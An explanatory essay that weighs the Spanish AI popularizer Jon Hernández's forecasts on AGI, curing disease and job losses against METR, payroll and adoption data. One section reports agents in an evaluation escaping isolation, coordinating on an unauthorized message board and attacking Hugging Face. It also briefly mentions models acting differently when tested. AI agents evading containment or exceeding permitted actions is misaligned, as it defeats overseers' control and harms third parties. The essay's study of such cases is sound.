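# Jon Hernández's warnings about artificial general intelligence and jobs

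## Jon Hernández's career, audience and place in Spanish-language media

Jon Hernández is a Spanish popularizer of artificial intelligence (AI). The Spanish term is *divulgador*, someone who explains a technical subject to the public, with or without research training. He worked as a photographer until he became interested in AI in 2023. By late 2026 his YouTube channel had more than 800,000 subscribers, and news sites in Spain and Argentina were running headlines based on his remarks. He argues that AI is advancing faster than most people realize, that people may lose control of it, and that it will take over much of the work now done on computers. He also argues that anyone who learns to use it early will have an advantage over those who wait.

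*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them, so someone who requires only competence at office tasks can expect AGI sooner than someone who requires original science in every field. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *AI agents* already exist. They are programs that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer, without an instruction for each step. A chatbot asked about trains to Seville returns text, while an agent can open the railway's website, compare the times and buy the ticket.

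### From photography to AI

Hernández's change of career began in 2023, when he came across a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky and started reading about AI, according to Morales (2026) in *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo por no usar*, an interview for the Argentine news site Infobae. Yudkowsky is an American writer who has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since the early 2000s. In the article, he argued that if anyone builds such an AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die, because nobody knows how to make it care about human life. He thought the six-month pause that an open letter had just proposed was far too weak, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which governments should enforce even by bombing data centres that broke it.

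Hernández did not respond by campaigning for a halt to AI. In an October 2026 interview, he told Morales that his change of trade "was not voluntary" and that he had first planned to become the photographer who used AI to take work from other photographers. He sold all his cameras about two years before the interview. Morales describes the idea behind the conversation as taking hold of AI before everyone else does.

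Both influences are still visible in his work, and they are in tension. Being quick with AI tools protects nobody if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence. But if the main danger is a competitor who adopts AI first, a worldwide halt would remove the advantage Hernández urges people to seize. It is possible to hold both views by treating competition for work as the problem now and the risk to everyone as a later one, but a listener who hears only one of them will get a very different picture of him.

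A year before Hernández started, Jot Down Kids' *Dot CSV* (2022) already described Carlos Santana Vega, whose YouTube channel has the same name, as one of the best-known AI popularizers in Spanish. Santana's videos explain recent developments simply enough for a general audience and also help viewers learn to program the systems themselves. By Morales's paraphrase, Hernández instead considers it a waste of time to understand why the technology works, since tomorrow it will work differently, and finds it more useful to ask how it affects you and what you can get out of it. The press sheet for his book *La hostIA que viene* (2026), from his publisher, Planeta, says he started "almost by chance" and likes to call himself a normal person who saw early that AI would change society and decided to train in it.

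Hernández uses the tools he talks about. He told Morales that the development that most surprised him in three years came in December 2025, when models began to use tools and agents became real. In January and February 2026 he built his own with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and stopped using ChatGPT and Claude. He went back to them once they had agents built in. He therefore knows from experience what the tools can do in an ordinary working day, but he depends on other people for how the models work inside and when AGI will arrive.

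He is fairly open about that dependence. In *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo* (Hadad, 2026), the interviewer asked why leading figures in AI had lately begun to voice distrust of it. Hernández answered that this was not new, and that in 2023 his channel was already carrying news of scientists who thought AI was moving too fast and could lead to trouble. Much of his role in public debate is to retell researchers' warnings in plain Spanish, often with a date attached. His viewers would never otherwise hear most of these researchers.

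### The channel, the podcast, the courses and the book

Hernández's YouTube channel, La Inteligencia Artificial, carries news, analysis and tools. Morales and Hadad, writing about two weeks apart, both reported that it had more than 800,000 subscribers. Planeta, which has a book to sell, says in its sheet that the channel draws millions of views a month. The sheet also lists an Instagram account, jonhernandezia.

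On his podcast, Hernández interviews researchers, business people and other prominent figures in AI, some of whom disagree with the way he talks about it. His guest in an episode of 3 April 2025 was Ramon López de Mántaras, a veteran Spanish AI researcher. According to a list of sources from Cotec (2026), a Spanish foundation for innovation, López de Mántaras argued that AI is software and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what it does. He proposed "advanced information processors" instead. To his credit, Hernández let his own audience hear the objection, but it did not persuade him. In September 2026 he told the Basque research centre Tecnalia, in its *El futuro no será de quien más sepa de inteligencia artificial*, that people can attempt far more than before because they now have "an intelligence" at their side.

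Hernández has built a business around his channel. He gives talks, advises companies and professionals on adapting to AI, and teaches courses. According to Hadad, Hernández also directs the master's course in artificial intelligence at BIG School, a Spanish online school. He therefore has a commercial interest in public demand for AI training, which is relevant when judging his advice that people get trained.

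Planeta published Hernández's first book, *La hostIA que viene*, on 27 May 2026. The title is a pun on *hostia*, which means the communion wafer but is also a coarse everyday word in Spain for a hard blow, so *la hostia que viene* means roughly "the wallop that's coming". The capitals in *hostIA* spell IA, for *inteligencia artificial*. In its sheet for the book, Planeta promises reasons to worry about the *hostia* that is about to land on us. Spaniards also say that something *es la hostia* when they find it amazing, and that sense fits too, since Planeta promises in the same sentence to describe the technology's "incredible benefits". According to Morales, Hernández asks in the book what will happen on the day an AI refuses to obey.

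### On stage, on the radio and on other people's podcasts

Business audiences took an interest in Hernández early. *Jon Hernández Vallve*, his speaker page for the digital business congress DES-SHOW, lists a twenty-minute talk on 11 June about how AI is changing the world "and therefore your company". The talk was scheduled for the main auditorium as part of a summit for chief executives, and entry required a premium pass. DES-SHOW's page for another speaker, *Antonio Ordóñez*, indicates that the congress was held in Málaga in 2025. The organizers called Hernández one of Spain's most popular AI communicators, two years after he had started researching the subject on his own.

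Other appearances are harder to date. The Argentine business daily El Cronista has published at least two undated articles based on things he said elsewhere. *Jon Hernández, experto en inteligencia artificial* draws on his appearance on the podcast Roca Project, which was about how people misuse ChatGPT. *Jon Hernández sobre el futuro laboral* draws on an interview about remote work with the Spanish news outlet 20minutos. That interview must predate 2026, since the article refers to that year as still to come.

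On 7 June 2026 Hernández presented the book on *Cruce de cables*, a technology programme on the public station Radio Nacional de España, in an episode titled *'La hostIA que viene', amigos de lo ajeno y un cinemista*. The summary at the top of RTVE's page for the episode calls him "Jon Fernández", though the text below has his name right. The mistake probably arose because Jon Fernández, from the video game site Devuego, recommended a game in the same episode.

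Sbrocco's *IA para Pymes*, published in the newspaper Los Andes on 24 September 2026, reported that Hernández had been one of the main speakers that month at an AI summit for small and medium-sized businesses in Mendoza, Argentina. Somos PyMEs ran the summit, where he spoke about productivity, agents, employment and how AI changes companies. Infobae published Morales's interview about a month later. According to its subheading, he sees Latin America as more awake to AI than Europe.

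In November, Hernández then appeared on two podcasts with similar names, the Spanish presenter Uri Sabat's *La fórmula del éxito* and Infobae's *La Fórmula Podcast*. Hadad's article of 13 November accompanied the Infobae episode. News coverage of the two appeared within four days, so remarks from one are easily credited to the other.

### How a podcast remark becomes a headline

On 9 November 2026 the Spanish technology site Genbeta reported a forecast about jobs that Hernández had made a little over two hours and four minutes into the Sabat interview. Its article, *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), links to that point in the video. The first paragraph quotes him as saying that in two years anyone not fluent in AI "will be out of the labour market".

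The headline also attributes a quotation to Hernández, but the wording is different. It reads that within two years fluent use of AI "will determine who keeps a job". The article never quotes him as saying that. The headline is a paraphrase presented as a quotation, and it is slightly milder than his own sentence, which is about people being shut out of work altogether and not just about who keeps a job.

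Genbeta's headline also left out the limits on the claim. The text explains that he meant only Spain and thought it might happen sooner elsewhere, that he made an exception for jobs that don't involve a computer, and that the two-year period is his personal forecast. The line under the headline names the podcast and mentions his argument that companies adopt AI slowly. The article as a whole is therefore reasonably fair, but someone who sees only the headline in a news feed gets a prediction with a deadline and no qualifications. The text calls him a *divulgador*, while the headline calls him an "expert in AI".

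The article's closing paragraphs, on the World Economic Forum's employment projections and the need to check ChatGPT's answers, are Genbeta's own additions. A hurried reader could easily mistake them for Hernández's views.

A few days earlier, the Argentine site El Destape had left an attribution out of a headline, which matters more than a change of wording. The headline of *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026) attributes to Hernández the claim that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred, but in the body of the article he says the claim comes from "very important scientists". El Destape also wrote that his statement had shaken the scientific world, which would be odd, since he had credited it to scientists.

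El Cronista's article on remote work also overstates the scope of the forecast in its web address, according to which AI will replace any job within a year. The passage it quotes from the 20minutos interview is about any *remote* job. That is still a drastic forecast, but it excludes in-person work such as bus driving, nursing and bricklaying.

Hernández cannot control any of this, but he does supply short sentences that give a round number of years. The quotations in the body of an article are a much better record for checking his forecasts later than the headline, and the recording is better still.

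### Reach and influence

There is good evidence of his reach, including the subscriber count, a book from one of Spain's largest publishers, national radio, a main-speaker slot on another continent, and a steady run of press articles that report his podcast remarks as news. Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Subscribers are counted by account, and many may rarely watch. Several of the articles reuse one interview for a new audience, so ten headlines don't necessarily mean that editors sought him out ten times.

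Hernández's influence on public opinion or policy is not established. Planeta, his publisher, calls him one of the most influential voices on AI in Spain and the Spanish-speaking world, but its press sheet offers no evidence for this. Good evidence would be something such as a survey of viewers before and after they watched him, or a law, parliamentary hearing or company decision traceable to his arguments. The Cotec list comes closest, because Cotec, a foundation concerned with innovation, used his podcast as a source. However, it took from the episode his guest's objection to the word "intelligence".

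## His claims about general AI, rapid progress and human control

Hernández sets deadlines freely, but it is hard to find a dated forecast for AGI in his own words, or a definition of AGI that he has committed to. His publisher, Planeta, says in its sheet for his book that the world will be "completely unrecognisable" within a few years, a phrase that could describe almost any amount of change. He may well have named a year somewhere in his many hours of video, but any headline that attributes a dated AGI prediction to him deserves suspicion until someone produces the recording.

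It is similarly hard to find any date or probability that Hernández himself gives for superintelligence or human extinction, although Yudkowsky's article on that danger drew him to AI. The source list for Fundación Cotec's *Mis derechos, mi futuro*, a video about AI, includes less careful forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than people the following year.

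### An AGI forecast by another name

In the interview that El Cronista drew on, Hernández said that within about a year AI would be able to replace any remote job at human quality. He didn't call this AGI, and whether it qualifies depends on the definition.

*A hombros de ¿delirantes?* (Movia, 2023) quotes a common definition of AGI as AI that surpasses human ability at most tasks with economic value. A system that could take over any remote job would come close, since it could do accounting, programming, translation, legal drafting and a good deal of management. But Hernández spoke of equalling people, while this definition requires surpassing them, and a lot of valuable work, such as nursing, cooking and building, can't be done remotely. If AGI only has to do most *intellectual* work at least as well as people, his remote-work forecast is a forecast of AGI by about 2026.

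Bergmann and Downie (2024) use a stricter definition in IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. They describe a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and note that academics have not agreed on what would qualify. Hernández's forecast of AGI for about 2026 concerns remote work, which does not include every task, so he has made no forecast under this stricter definition. That is a good reason to quote what he said about jobs without using the term AGI.

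### Exponential progress and the birth of agents

In the same interview, Hernández conceded that AI could not yet do anybody's whole job. For AI to go from that to doing every remote job within a year sounds absurd unless progress compounds, which he thinks it does. On 4 November 2026, El Destape quoted him as saying that "we are in an exponential evolution" and that humans are bad at handling exponential change.

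A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Ten doublings turn 1 into 1,024. Someone who sees the first three, from 1 to 8, and expects each of the next seven to add about as much will greatly underestimate the total, even though the estimate seems sensible to them.

His favourite example is agents. *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo* (Morales, 2026) paraphrases him as dating their real birth to December 2025. He placed a second jump in mid-2026, with the applications Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. Taken literally, the first date is late. Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Both were slow and clumsy. December 2025 makes more sense as the date when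 agents became good enough for Hernández to give them work, which he did within weeks.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of this kind of progress. Its unit is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, ran each model on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve has the form

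$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On 20 November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. The rise from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months implies a slightly slower average, with a doubling about every 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

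At either rate, the horizon in December 2025 would be between four and six hours. That fits Hernández's experience surprisingly well. The curve has no jump, but a tool that can be trusted with half a working day of work feels very different from one that can be trusted with ten minutes. Someone who tried the more capable tool after a few months away could easily believe that something new had just appeared.

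The measure has limits that matter for his wider claims. The 27-hour figure is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate, and the model may finish much sooner. In the 2025 paper, the horizon at 80% success was about a fifth as long. If that ratio still held, the 80% horizon would now be between five and six hours. The tasks are largely software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas much office work is harder to check, such as deciding which of two clients to prioritize. METR's hours also slightly overstate what an employer would save, because people new to a piece of software work more slowly than the employee who maintains it.

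None of this supports the view that progress is slow, and Hernández is right that AI is improving exponentially at software. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks, and that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

His argument is much weaker when he extends the trend over a decade. Ten years of doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by about ten billion, to tasks that would take one person more than a hundred million years of full-time work. That figure is meaningless, because either the trend slows or the measure stops making sense long before then, and METR is already having trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. An exponential is a decent guide to next year, but it is very little help in predicting 2036, the date of his boldest claim.

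### Curing every disease in ten years

El Destape quotes Hernández as saying, "In ten years we cure all diseases." He immediately qualified this, saying he didn't know whether people would be able to prevent diseases from developing, but they would at least cure them, "treat them", within the decade. He admitted that this sounds like madness.

Hernández switches between curing and treating disease in the same sentence, so a critic in 2036 could judge it right or wrong from the same facts. Insulin has made type 1 diabetes treatable since the 1920s but has never cured anyone of it. A large share of diseases are already "treatable" if the word means that doctors have something useful to offer, but hardly any chronic illness is if it means that patients get rid of the disease.

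He supports the claim with the forecast he borrowed from unnamed scientists that ten years will bring more progress than the last hundred. *Anthropic CEO shares his views on the risks of generative AI* (Garcia Taboada, 2026) describes a similar idea from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In an essay, Amodei imagines AI condensing a century of scientific progress into a decade and eradicating diseases, though nothing shows that Hernández had him in mind.

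Even if the scientists are right, the disease claim doesn't follow. Over the last hundred years, medicine produced antibiotics, the polio vaccine and organ transplants, but dementia, most rare genetic disorders and many cancers still have no cure. Another century's worth of progress, however quickly it came, might also leave many diseases without one.

Hernández also said that a hundred years ago "we lobotomized people", which now seems barbaric, and asked people to think how today's treatments will look in ten years. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began the operations in 1935, a little under a hundred years ago. Hernández is probably right that some current treatments will look crude. But lobotomy also shows that doctors can adopt a terrible treatment on thin evidence and take decades to abandon it, which is why medicine now insists on slow trials before a promising molecule can reach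 pharmacies.

AI has sped up finding drugs far more than testing them. To find a drug, researchers choose a target in the body, usually a protein, and design a molecule that acts on it. Much of that work is computation, whereas testing the drug means giving it to people and waiting. In Phase 1, researchers check that people tolerate it. In Phase 2, they look for a dose and early signs of benefit. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

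Rentosertib is further along in development than almost any other drug found with AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule. Xu and colleagues followed 71 patients for twelve weeks in a Phase 2a trial, reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty people, so a few unusual patients can move an average that far.

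Only a larger trial can settle the matter. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that a patient received the first dose in Phase 3 on 9 September 2026. It calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so around 2030. Even then, rentosertib would join other drugs that already slow pulmonary fibrosis, and a successful trial would not make the disease curable.

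At that pace, any drug that enters Phase 3 after 2033 will miss Hernández's deadline. According to El Destape, he expects AI to speed up the trials as well. It can help by choosing patients, picking doses and ruling out weak candidates early, but a trial that needs five years of follow-up will still take at least that long. Better early markers would probably help his timetable most. These are measurements taken after a few months that reliably predict how patients will be doing years later, and regulators can sometimes approve a drug based on them. Many new treatments seem likely by 2036, but curing all diseases by then seems unlikely.

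### "A technology we do not understand"

The speed of AI progress makes Hernández hopeful about medicine but uneasy about control. Hadad quoted him in the headline of the November 2026 podcast interview: "We are creating a technology that we do not understand." Hernández also talked about threats to cybersecurity in the interview.

The claim is fair, except that engineers do understand how they made a language model and can follow every step of its arithmetic. They often can't explain why it gave one answer and not another, or predict what it will do in a situation that nobody tested. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and can point to the line that produced a given result. The developers of a language model instead write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody chooses what each number is for. People who build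 these systems admit that they often can't explain them. Among Amodei's proposals, Garcia Taboada lists a "science of interpretation" to find out what happens inside models that often work as black boxes.

Not knowing why something works is not always dangerous. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and their ignorance did them little harm. But aspirin does much the same thing in every patient, so long use is a good test of it. An agent with access to a computer constantly meets new situations, and it may behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. The arrival of agents therefore matters to Hernández's warning as well as to his forecasts. He tells ordinary users not to waste time on why the technology works, which is consistent with his alarm only if someone else is working to understand it.

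On 8 May 2026, less than three weeks before his book came out, Hernández interviewed the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI and has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn about it. Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an essay about Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, treats the conversation as a sign of the times rather than ordinary technology talk.

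### The day an AI refuses to obey

The question Morales takes from the book, about an AI that refuses to obey, suggests an AI that is given an order and openly refuses it. Two months after the book came out, something close to what he feared happened, but it didn't look anything like an open refusal.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

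According to a second-hand account by the Spanish writer Martín Sacristán (2026), in *¿Va a matarnos a todos la inteligencia artificial?*, the agents got round restrictions that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They traded thousands of messages, in which they organized themselves with leaders, volunteers and even martyrs. One message proposed a "final sacrifice" by agents whose usefulness was close to zero. Sacristán opens the essay by complaining about the industry's exaggerated promises, but still calls this a much more tangible threat than the earlier ones.

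The agents broke the limits on how they were allowed to do their task while trying to do it well. A developer who watches for refusals would have seen nothing wrong. The incident supports Hernández's general worry but makes his question look too narrow. An AI can disobey one instruction while carrying out another, and this may be harder to notice than a refusal because the work keeps getting done.

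It also falls short of loss of control in the strict sense, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Within weeks, an outside evaluator was working out what the agents had done and why. But isolation, a basic precaution, failed against a large group of agents working together, which weakens the case that it will be enough to contain more capable systems.

### Three Spanish objections

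Of the three critics here, only Ramon López de Mántaras put his objection to Hernández directly. In April 2025, he told Hernández on the podcast that AI is software, not intelligence. Fundación Cotec's one-sentence summary of the episode includes no reply from Hernández.

The objection is useful against some of Hernández's language. "Refuses to obey" suggests a will, and so does talk of leaders and martyrs on a message board. A model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding drama whether or not anything inside it resembles a human motive. But the objection offers little reassurance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were software too, and calling a system an "advanced information processor", López de Mántaras's preferred term, doesn't make it less able to get out of a test environment or do someone's job.

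Cristian Canton, who used to head AI work at Meta and now leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, disagrees about what to fear. His interview with del Castillo (2026), *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, was published on 15 September under the headline "It is not going to kill us all". He said the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions.

This counts more against Yudkowsky than against Hernández, whose warnings about control don't depend on everyone dying. Misuse is a serious danger, and a criminal can do harm with an AI that obeys him. But the July break-in is evidence that misuse isn't the only danger. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a company's own evaluation, with no criminal directing them, so a government that guarded only against malicious people would have missed the attack.

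Julio Gonzalo, a professor at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, spoke on the radio station Onda Cero in the same week, after the heads of the main AI companies had called for slower development. "There is a race to achieve artificial superintelligence," he said in the interview reported by Portillo (2026). This partly supports Hernández, since a race is a good explanation for why companies would build something before they understand it. But if the executives who warn about superintelligence are also competing to build it, a popularizer like Hernández who repeats their warnings may be repeating their sales pitch, or their case for rules that suit them.

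Two months later, Hernández reminded Hadad that scientists were already voicing such worries in 2023, which partly answers the suspicion of a sales motive. Some of those scientists, including Bengio, worked at universities and had no model to sell. Their warnings about control may still be wrong, but a sales motive is a poor explanation for them. It is a more plausible explanation for the forecasts of sudden abundance, such as the end of disease.

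## His forecasts of job losses among office workers

Hernández's forecasts about work have shorter deadlines than his forecast about disease, so they are easier to test. The earliest, from the 20minutos interview, is that AI would match people at any remote job within about a year. El Cronista, which had reported this forecast by February 2026, also quotes a broader version, that in 2026 AI could replace any job done with a computer. His examples were customer service, technical support, content writing and administrative work.

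He expected interns to lose their jobs first, because companies usually give them simple tasks, which are the easiest to automate. He made an exception for work that people would be reluctant to trust to a machine, and said he would hesitate to leave his children with a robot nanny.

In October 2026 he told Morales that AI would affect even a 60-year-old and that "nobody is safe". In November, on Uri Sabat's podcast, he made his two-year forecast for people in Spain who aren't fluent in AI. That period ends in November 2028. A few days after the podcast, Hadad's article summarized his view as saying that work based on repetitive tasks won't last much longer, without giving a year.

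Hernández's one-year forecast is about what AI can do, and his two-year forecast is about whom employers will hire and keep, so it would be unfair to say that he missed one deadline and simply set a later one. AI could reach the predicted abilities without causing any layoffs if employers ignored it. The predicted job losses could happen even if AI stopped improving, provided employers made much more use of the AI they already have.

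But he blurred the difference himself. In the 20minutos interview, he also said that jobs done from home could disappear in less than a year, and that the change would be inevitable once AI worked faster and without errors. By November 2026, he was explaining why employers had been slower than expected.

Martin Hilbert, who studies digital technology at the University of California, Davis, made a similar but milder forecast in Infobae's *Ignorar la IA podría costar el empleo y la supervivencia profesional* (2025). He said that professionals who use AI would replace those who don't within two or three years. The workers replaced in his forecast may find other work, whereas those in Hernández's are out of the labour market.

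### The adoption-lag argument

Hernández's case for the two-year forecast, as Genbeta reported it, depends on the *adoption lag*, the time between AI being able to do a task and employers using it for that task. It has four premises:

1. AI can do much of the work that people now do on computers.
2. Employers adopt it slowly, because of cost, company culture or a boss who is "a dinosaur".
3. In Spain, the lag will shrink enough within two years to change who has a job.
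4. People who are fluent in AI will be the ones employers want.

Hernández compared the delay to the way some companies still don't use Excel and some couriers still ask for a signature on paper. He said that, for now, people who know little about AI are lucky that their boss knows even less: "If your boss knew what I know, he would already have replaced you." He also sees the delay as time for workers to catch up.

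His argument needs the fourth premise, but he didn't quite state it. Even if people who aren't fluent lose their jobs, fluent people won't necessarily keep theirs. The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the first. An employer has little reason to pay someone to operate AI that can do an entire job at human quality. A person who handles the tools well is worth more if AI can do only part of the job, because somebody still has to do the rest. Fluency therefore offers less protection the closer his one-year forecast comes to being true.

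### Tasks and whole jobs

The first premise is strongest for programming, where METR's time horizons have risen quickly, and harder to support for whole jobs. An opinion article in El Español, *¿Por qué la IA no ha destruido aún miles de puestos?* (2026), pointed out in September that there was still no job in which AI systematically handled every task. The article makes a general argument and isn't aimed at Hernández, who had already conceded the point.

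It doesn't refute his one-year forecast either, because it describes what employers get AI to do, and slow adoption would produce the same findings even if AI could do much more. But the forecast covers "any remote job", so a single remote job that AI can't do would make it false. With a few weeks of 2026 left, AI does a great deal of remote work well, but nobody has shown that it can do all of it.

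A payroll clerk calculates wages, chases missing timesheets, explains deductions to colleagues and answers for the figures if the tax office asks. An AI that does only the first two well can't replace a clerk, but it may let a company with five clerks manage with three. So the absence of fully automated jobs is not very reassuring, and it makes more sense to look at how many people employers hire than to wait for an occupation to vanish.

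### What payroll data show about young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how far a language model could take on their tasks, and compared workers of different ages.

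Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. Had young people's employment in exposed jobs kept pace, it would also stand at 1.10 times its starting level, but it stands at 0.89:

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

The study's main result is a 19% gap, up from 15% in the same calculation a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the economists found no widespread job displacement.

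These numbers seem to support Hernández's forecast that interns would be hit first, although the study covers young employees in general. The change is less dramatic than the one he describes, because employers have mostly hired fewer young workers rather than replacing the ones they had. Layoff counts don't include graduates who never get an offer.

It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. Rising rates make companies cut back on hiring, and rates rose sharply just as ChatGPT arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version, that the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms or control for remote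 work. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it more to support their own work.

That is fairly good evidence that AI played a part, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the whole country. They present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

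French data are consistent with this. *Generative AI* (October 2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the French central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. It covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

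Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. A company can hire fewer people without shrinking if fewer of its staff leave. Reduced hiring hurts people looking for a first permanent job, but people who already have one may not notice it.

Drawing on the same central bank's figures, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and says that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate. This link fits Hernández's forecasts, but the American gap persists after controlling for remote work, so working from home probably doesn't itself put someone at risk. Remote jobs are nearly all computer jobs, and a bookkeeper who goes to the office every day does much the same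 work as one who stays at home.

Canada fits this pattern less well. Between November 2022 and December 2025, total employment there grew both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Growth was generally weaker among younger employees, but also among less educated ones, who are less likely to hold the office jobs that AI affects most. An Irish government report came closer to the American and French results. Gizmodo quotes its finding that the adjustment has come mainly through hiring and entry, and much less through displacing existing workers.

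None of these studies shows employers pushing out experienced workers in the large numbers that "nobody is safe" would suggest. They can't rule that out for 2028. But the two-year forecast covers computer workers of every age, and the evidence of harm so far is mostly about people in their twenties.

### Spain

Hernández limited the two-year forecast to Spain, where there is less public evidence. The national statistics institute, INE, found that about a fifth of companies with ten or more employees used AI in early 2025. That supports his second premise, that employers are slow to adopt AI, but the figure predates the agents that he says changed everything.

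El Plural's *Javier Cañizares, CEO de Hirint* (2026) reported a 5% fall in job offers in computing and telecommunications in October. This is a modest drop in the sector where AI is most capable, and it covers vacancies in general, so it is weak evidence about beginners. Spain also had one of the highest youth unemployment rates in the European Union long before ChatGPT, so poor employment figures for young Spaniards are not in themselves evidence about AI.

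El Español's *El empleo ante la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported in August that 22% of companies were freezing entry-level hiring because of AI, although only 20% were getting real value from the technology. If that is right, some employers are hiring fewer beginners because of what they expect AI to do, and young people can lose opportunities before AI is able to do their work. A forecast like Hernández's could help cause those losses if enough managers believed it. But these are companies' own accounts of their motives, and blaming AI may sound better to shareholders than blaming weak sales.

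Some large employers say they are still recruiting. Mateos (2025), in the Spanish business newspaper Expansión, reported that the consulting and auditing firm EY takes on about 1,000 interns a year and that 85% of them join the staff. José Luis Risco, a partner there, said that the kind of junior employee EY looks for hasn't changed but that the daily work has. EY has an interest in sounding welcoming to graduates, and one firm can't represent a whole country. Still, moving roughly 850 interns a year into staff jobs doesn't match the predicted first wave of replacement, and the forecast's one-year period had already begun by the end of 2025.

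### Whether employers can catch up by November 2028

The third premise, which sets the forecast's date, is the weakest of the four. Hernández's own comparisons are evidence against it. Microsoft released Excel in 1985, so if some companies still don't use it, adoption can lag by more than forty years.

Economic history also suggests that workplaces change slowly. Electric power reached American cities in the 1880s, but factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s. At first, owners put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

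French companies may still be at an early stage of adopting generative AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 firms for the Banque de France between February and April 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, as were more than 80% of those with at least 500. But the total includes limited and experimental use, and only 31% of the users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains. These limits explain how the French Treasury could still describe adoption as modest in June (DG Trésor, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). Firms can buy subscriptions quickly, but deciding who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes can take years.

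There are reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. A company can start using it without rebuilding anything, and employees can give it instructions in ordinary Spanish. Agents can also work through the software a company already has, which removes some of the reorganization that earlier technologies required. And new firms can start with fewer people and take customers from slower ones, so the labour market can change even if some slow firms never adopt AI.

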